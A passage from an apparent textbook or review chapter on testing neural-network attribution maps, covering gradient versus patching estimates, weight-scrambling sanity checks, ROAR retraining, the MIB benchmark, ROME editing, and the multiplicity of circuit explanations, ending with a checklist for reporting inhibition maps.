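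Score-CAM uses channels to decide which parts of the image to occlude. It stretches each channel's grid to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that keeps only the places where the channel is active, and takes the class score on the masked image as the channel's importance. Score-CAM doesn't suppress the channel, so it measures how useful the region is to the network, whereas Ablation-CAM measures how much the network relies on the channel.

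### How well gradients predict removals

Recent comparisons in language models and related systems mostly use activation patching as the exact measurement, and the gradient estimate can agree poorly with it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written commands. For changes to direction words, the gradient estimate was positive and larger than for any other kind of change, but the measured effect was negative. With those changes excluded, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.10 for their sizes and 0.25 for their ranks, and neither was statistically significant. The estimates were reasonable in the early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

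Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the curvature of a unit's own activation function and that of the whole path from the unit to the output as possible sources of such errors, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the unit's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

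They instead correct for the curvature of the whole path by adding the next term of the Taylor series. In the notation used above, the estimate for a removal becomes

*E*(*w*) ≈ *w* × ∂*m*/∂*w* − ½*w*<sup>2</sup> × ∂<sup>2</sup>*m*/∂*w*<sup>2</sup>

For the probability of B on input *b*, the correction raises the estimated effect of *g* from 0.30 to 0.49, while the true effect is 0.44. It overshoots because the curvature also changes along the way. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the change into several steps. With five steps, it reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. The correction assumes the network is smooth, as most language models are. It can't help on a flat stretch of ReLU, where the gradient and curvature are both zero.

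An extra term that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate is unreliable. However, computing the term takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass. The method therefore saves computation over integrated gradients, but not over exact patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task in models of 8 billion parameters or more.

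Another approach is to measure the effects of a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example, and that the errors of different components on a single prompt tended to have the same sign. Their method therefore patches a sample of components and adds the median error to the estimates for the components it has not patched. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same compute only on the largest estimates.

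The errors also recur from one prompt to the next, so an inhibition map doesn't remove them by averaging over many inputs. When Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's typical error from separate prompts and added it to the averages, the error on a fact-completion task fell by 75 to 79%. They project that the method would save as much computation as the initial measurements use within a few thousand prompts.

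Measured agreement also depends on which components the comparison covers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effect of removing individual tokens from a model's text. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have scores close to zero and noise determines their order. Gradients may therefore be good enough to pick candidates for removal even when they rank the whole network poorly.

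### Disagreements that are not errors

Some low correlations come from comparing different quantities. *reward-lens* (2026) studied models that score the quality of answers, and compared how much each of 64 components adds directly to the score with how much the score changes when that component is patched. The rank correlations it reports for six qualities, such as helpfulness, were all 0.3 or lower, and three were negative. When one model scored helpfulness, the largest direct contribution came from the last layer, at 5.60 points, while the largest patching effect came from the first layer, at 30.31.

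Both measurements can be right, since one is a direct effect and the other a total effect. The first layer adds little to the score directly, but all the later layers depend on its output. The comparison used only one pair of answers for each quality, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but this difference between early and late layers is to be expected.

Patching and removal can disagree as well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that replacing any one of several components can change an answer even though removing any one of them does not. If two units each add 0.5 to B's lead over A, for a total lead of 1, removing either unit leaves B ahead by 0.5. But if each unit would add 1 to A's side on an image from class A, copying that activation into either unit puts A ahead by 0.5. Each unit looks decisive under patching but dispensable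 under removal, because patching adds evidence for A as well as taking away evidence for B.

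## Testing the maps against known answers and later interventions

A map can also be wrong, and comparing it with another map won't reveal this if both have the same fault. Researchers have therefore devised tests that a wrong map should fail.

### Scrambling the weights

A map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses its training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

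Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data.

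For integrated gradients, the result depended on the method of comparing heatmaps. The outline of a bird was still visible with several blocks of Inception v3 scrambled, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When the replacement value is black, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's score by its brightness, so the black background of a digit image scores zero whatever the weights are. The heatmap then has the shape of the digit even if the network has learned nothing.

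Later research questioned how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Its test used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One network was trained to name a shape and another to name a digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version, as did plain gradients. Perhaps it had failed earlier partly because a photograph with one main object leaves little else to highlight. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, doubt that anyone can predict how a heatmap should respond to artificial scrambling. They compare heatmaps from different stages of ordinary training instead, and require them to change when the network's answer changes and to stay the same when it doesn't. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its heatmaps varied too little on datasets of similar classes, such as bird species.

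An inhibition map should pass a scrambling test easily, because computing it requires running the network. Suppose scrambling changed the toy network's weight between *g* and A from −2 to 0.5. On input *b*, the effect of removing *g* on the logit for A would also change from −2 to 0.5. A map of the hidden units' class selectivity wouldn't change, because their activations don't depend on the weights above them.

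Readers can still misinterpret a map that passes. A scrambled network also produces a table of positive and negative effects, some of them large, and the colours don't show which entries are due to training. A heatmap built from removal effects can also keep its shape when the network is scrambled. In Ablation-CAM, scrambling only the later layers changes each channel's importance but not its activation grid, so if most of the grids highlight the same object, the heatmap may still highlight it.

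Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is correct. If someone computed a correct inhibition map but labeled its rows with the wrong unit numbers, every entry would still depend on the weights, so the map would pass even though its readers would look at the wrong units.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the pixels a map marks as important and measure how much accuracy falls. But the altered images differ from those the network was trained on, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are removed. The tests of Ablation-CAM have the same problem. To address it, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained new networks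 from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the replaced pixels should have held the information that the new networks need.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unfamiliar rather than from the missing information.

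The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet, averaged over five training runs. Lower figures mean a better ranking.

| How the pixels were ranked | Top 50% replaced | Top 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| By an edge detector | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| By gradients | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| By integrated gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| By guided backpropagation | 71.2% | 70.4% |
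| By SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| By VarGrad, using gradients | 39.2% | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than random choice here and on datasets of birds and food. The only exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than chance when 10% of the pixels were replaced. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all of them. Both compute the scores for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes their variance.

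Part of the improvement comes from squaring, which removes the sign of each score. Ranking scores from most positive to most negative puts strong evidence *against* a class at the bottom, where it is removed last. Squaring alone, without any noisy copies, made the basic methods slightly better than chance. But it doesn't account for most of the improvement, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest.

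They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with these four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

The main objection is that retraining produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative for the original network too. It is less safe to conclude from steady accuracy that the original network didn't use the removed pixels. If it recognised a bird by its beak, a new network trained on images with the beaks removed could learn to use the feathers. Accuracy would barely fall, even though the ranking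 had correctly identified what the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more a measure of which features matter in the dataset than of how one particular network works.

The altered images can also distort the comparison. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method removes a bird-shaped patch from every bird, the network can learn the shape of the hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is biased towards blurry heatmaps. This bias may have affected the results in the table above, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

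Retraining would be even less suitable for testing an inhibition map, because other units could take over a removed unit's function, as happened when Meyes and colleagues retrained VGG-19.

### Networks with a known mechanism

We know how the toy network works, so we can tell that a map that omits the network's duplicates is incomplete. Researchers do the same on a larger scale by building a mechanism into a network and checking whether a method finds it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights may not resemble those that training produces, so InterpBench trains a network to carry out a mechanism chosen in advance.

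The *MIB* benchmark includes a network of this second kind, trained to complete sentences containing two names using a known set of connections. Each method scores every connection, and the benchmark computes the probability that a connection in that set scores higher than one outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so for those the benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring connections and replaces the activations carried by the rest with activations from a different input. It then computes how much of the model's behaviour survives:

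*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the difference between the logits of two answers, and "nothing" means that every connection carries a replacement. If the logit difference is 3 in the whole model, −3 with everything replaced and 2.4 in the circuit, then *f* = 5.4/6 = 0.9. The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculates the average distance between *f* and 1, so the best score is zero. A circuit that leaves out connections harmful to the task can do better than the whole model, which puts *f* above 1. This measure counts that as an error, but a second measure gives it a higher score.

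The table compares removal-based, gradient-based and mask-based methods. In all of them, the replacement activations come from another input chosen for the purpose.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, two names (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, two names (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
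| Gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but much worse than the gradient methods on Qwen-2.5, and it did worse than chance at finding the planted circuit. The poor results are surprising because gradient methods are supposed to approximate what exact patching measures. *MIB* suggests that exact patching did poorly because it is so slow that it had to be run on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are replaced together.

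Testing connections one at a time could allow an approximation to do better, just as integrated gradients detect the toy network's duplicates that single removals miss. A lack of examples alone seems unlikely to explain a score of 0.28, since random noise would push the score towards 0.5. But there is only one planted network, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The comparison also shows why a known answer is useful. On the ordinary models, gradient estimates that used replacement activations from another input nearly always beat those that used averages or optimal constants. *MIB* calls this expected, because the scoring uses the same kind of replacement. On the planted circuit, the order reversed. Averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and activations from another input 0.73. Part of the advantage on ordinary models may therefore come from matching the scoring method.

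Methods that score whole components, as most inhibition maps do, performed poorly. The gradient estimate for components scored 0.30 on the planted circuit and 0.38 on GPT-2 small. Keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, including those the task doesn't use, so the resulting circuit can't be as small as one built from individual connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did discarding components whose contributions were unstable.

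### Predicting a new answer

*MIB* has a second set of tests for claims about what a component represents, which are more informative than claims that it matters for a task. Suppose someone claims that part of a language model stores whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. The model has to carry to get 17 + 25 = 42, but not to add 30 + 47. If the claim is right, copying that part's activations from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32, which few kinds of general damage would produce.

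In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method matched such predictions 65% of the time for the carry at the best layer. This suggests that the method found only part of what stores the carry, or that the model doesn't add in quite this way. Matches were more frequent for other claims. For the answer to easy multiple-choice science questions, a mask over single units matched every prediction at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed to be easier to interpret, did no better than single units.

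### Whether a map shows where to edit

One reason to find out where a network stores something is to change it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works for facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. For example, when a sentence should end with the Space Needle's city, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

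They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The success of an edit was

(*p*<sub>after</sub> − *p*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>before</sub>)

where *p* is the probability of the false answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should succeed most at the layers with the largest tracing effects. For 652 facts that the model knew, the correlation at layer 6, ROME's usual target, was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across layers and facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

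ROME may succeed too often to be a good test of tracing. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero, which is close to inhibition.

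They think causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing depends on where a change can override that information, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. In the toy network, removing *h*<sub>1</sub> has no effect when the input is *a*, so a map of single removals gives no reason to edit it. But *h*<sub>1</sub> is still a good place to edit, because it is active on *a* and silent on *b*. Adding a weight of 3 from *h*<sub>1</sub> to B raises B's logit on *a* to 3, above A's 2, and leaves *b* unchanged.

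This also weakens the common argument that something is stored in a particular place because editing that place changes the behaviour. If the same edit works almost everywhere, its success at one place is no evidence about storage. Researchers would also have to show that the edit fails, or works less well, elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues caution that they studied only short factual sentences in two models, both small by today's standards. Their result is about changing weights to insert or adjust content. An inhibition map measures the effect of switching off a component, so it remains a direct guide for someone who only wants to switch components off, at least on similar inputs.

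### Several explanations that all pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed.

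They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Some of these would contradict each other as explanations of how the network works. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

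They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for units that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value and checked that the network's answer changed as the procedure predicted, as in the carrying example. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure, so even checking specific predicted answers can fail to rule out rival explanations.

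Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to a procedure rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

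The circuit counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. The whole network counts as a perfect circuit, and adding a harmless connection to a smaller perfect circuit produces another, so many of the 85 may be versions of one another. Running a circuit alone also tests only whether it is sufficient. Requiring that the network fail without the circuit would probably exclude some candidates, and Méloux and colleagues recommend criteria that also account for the parts left out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because a difference of one unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

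For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that works reliably may be enough, but finding out what the network actually computes requires a way to choose between explanations. Each entry in an inhibition map is a measurement with one correct value for a given network, set of inputs, output and replacement value, so this problem arises when someone infers a mechanism from the entries, not in the entries themselves.

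### Making a map's claims testable

In the 2020 workshop paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt argue that researchers too often accept a picture because it matches their intuitions. Heatmaps are one of their examples. People expect an object's edges to be important, and gradient methods tend to highlight edges, so the heatmaps look right whether or not they describe the network. The paper cites a 2017 study in which such maps didn't help people predict a network's answers, and a 2020 study in which they helped only a little.

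They propose stating in advance what result would show a claim to be false, and they illustrate this by improving a hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" can't be tested, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The claim that such neurons exist can be tested, but finding some would show little about whether the network uses them. A better hypothesis is that accuracy will fall without them. The strongest version is that removing neurons selective for curves will harm recognition of round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing those combinations should do more damage.

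A row of an inhibition map can also be turned into a testable prediction. "Unit 19 handles ones" is too vague to refute. A testable version would predict that, on new images, removing unit 19 lowers accuracy on ones by at least 20 percentage points more than on any other digit, and lowers accuracy on ones more than removing a random unit from the same layer does. A result that fails either comparison would refute the claim. Researchers would need to set the thresholds before seeing the results, since they could otherwise choose thresholds that the results already meet.

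The tests in this section suggest that anyone who publishes an inhibition map should report:

1. The inputs, the recorded output, the suppression strength and the replacement value, with the map repeated for at least one other replacement value.
2. The same map for a copy of the network with scrambled weights, and a correlation between the two maps that keeps the signs.
3. The effect of random removals from the same layer, separately for each class.
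4. How much each effect varies between inputs, and whether it recurs on images that played no part in choosing the units.
5. The joint effect of removing the units said to serve a class, and what the network can still do with only those units left in the layer.
6. How well the same procedure recovers a planted mechanism, preferably one with duplicates.
7. At least one prediction made before the test, with the result that would have refuted it.
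8. Whether other sets of units of the same size pass the same tests.
9. If the map is meant to guide an edit, how well the same edit works in places that the map doesn't recommend.
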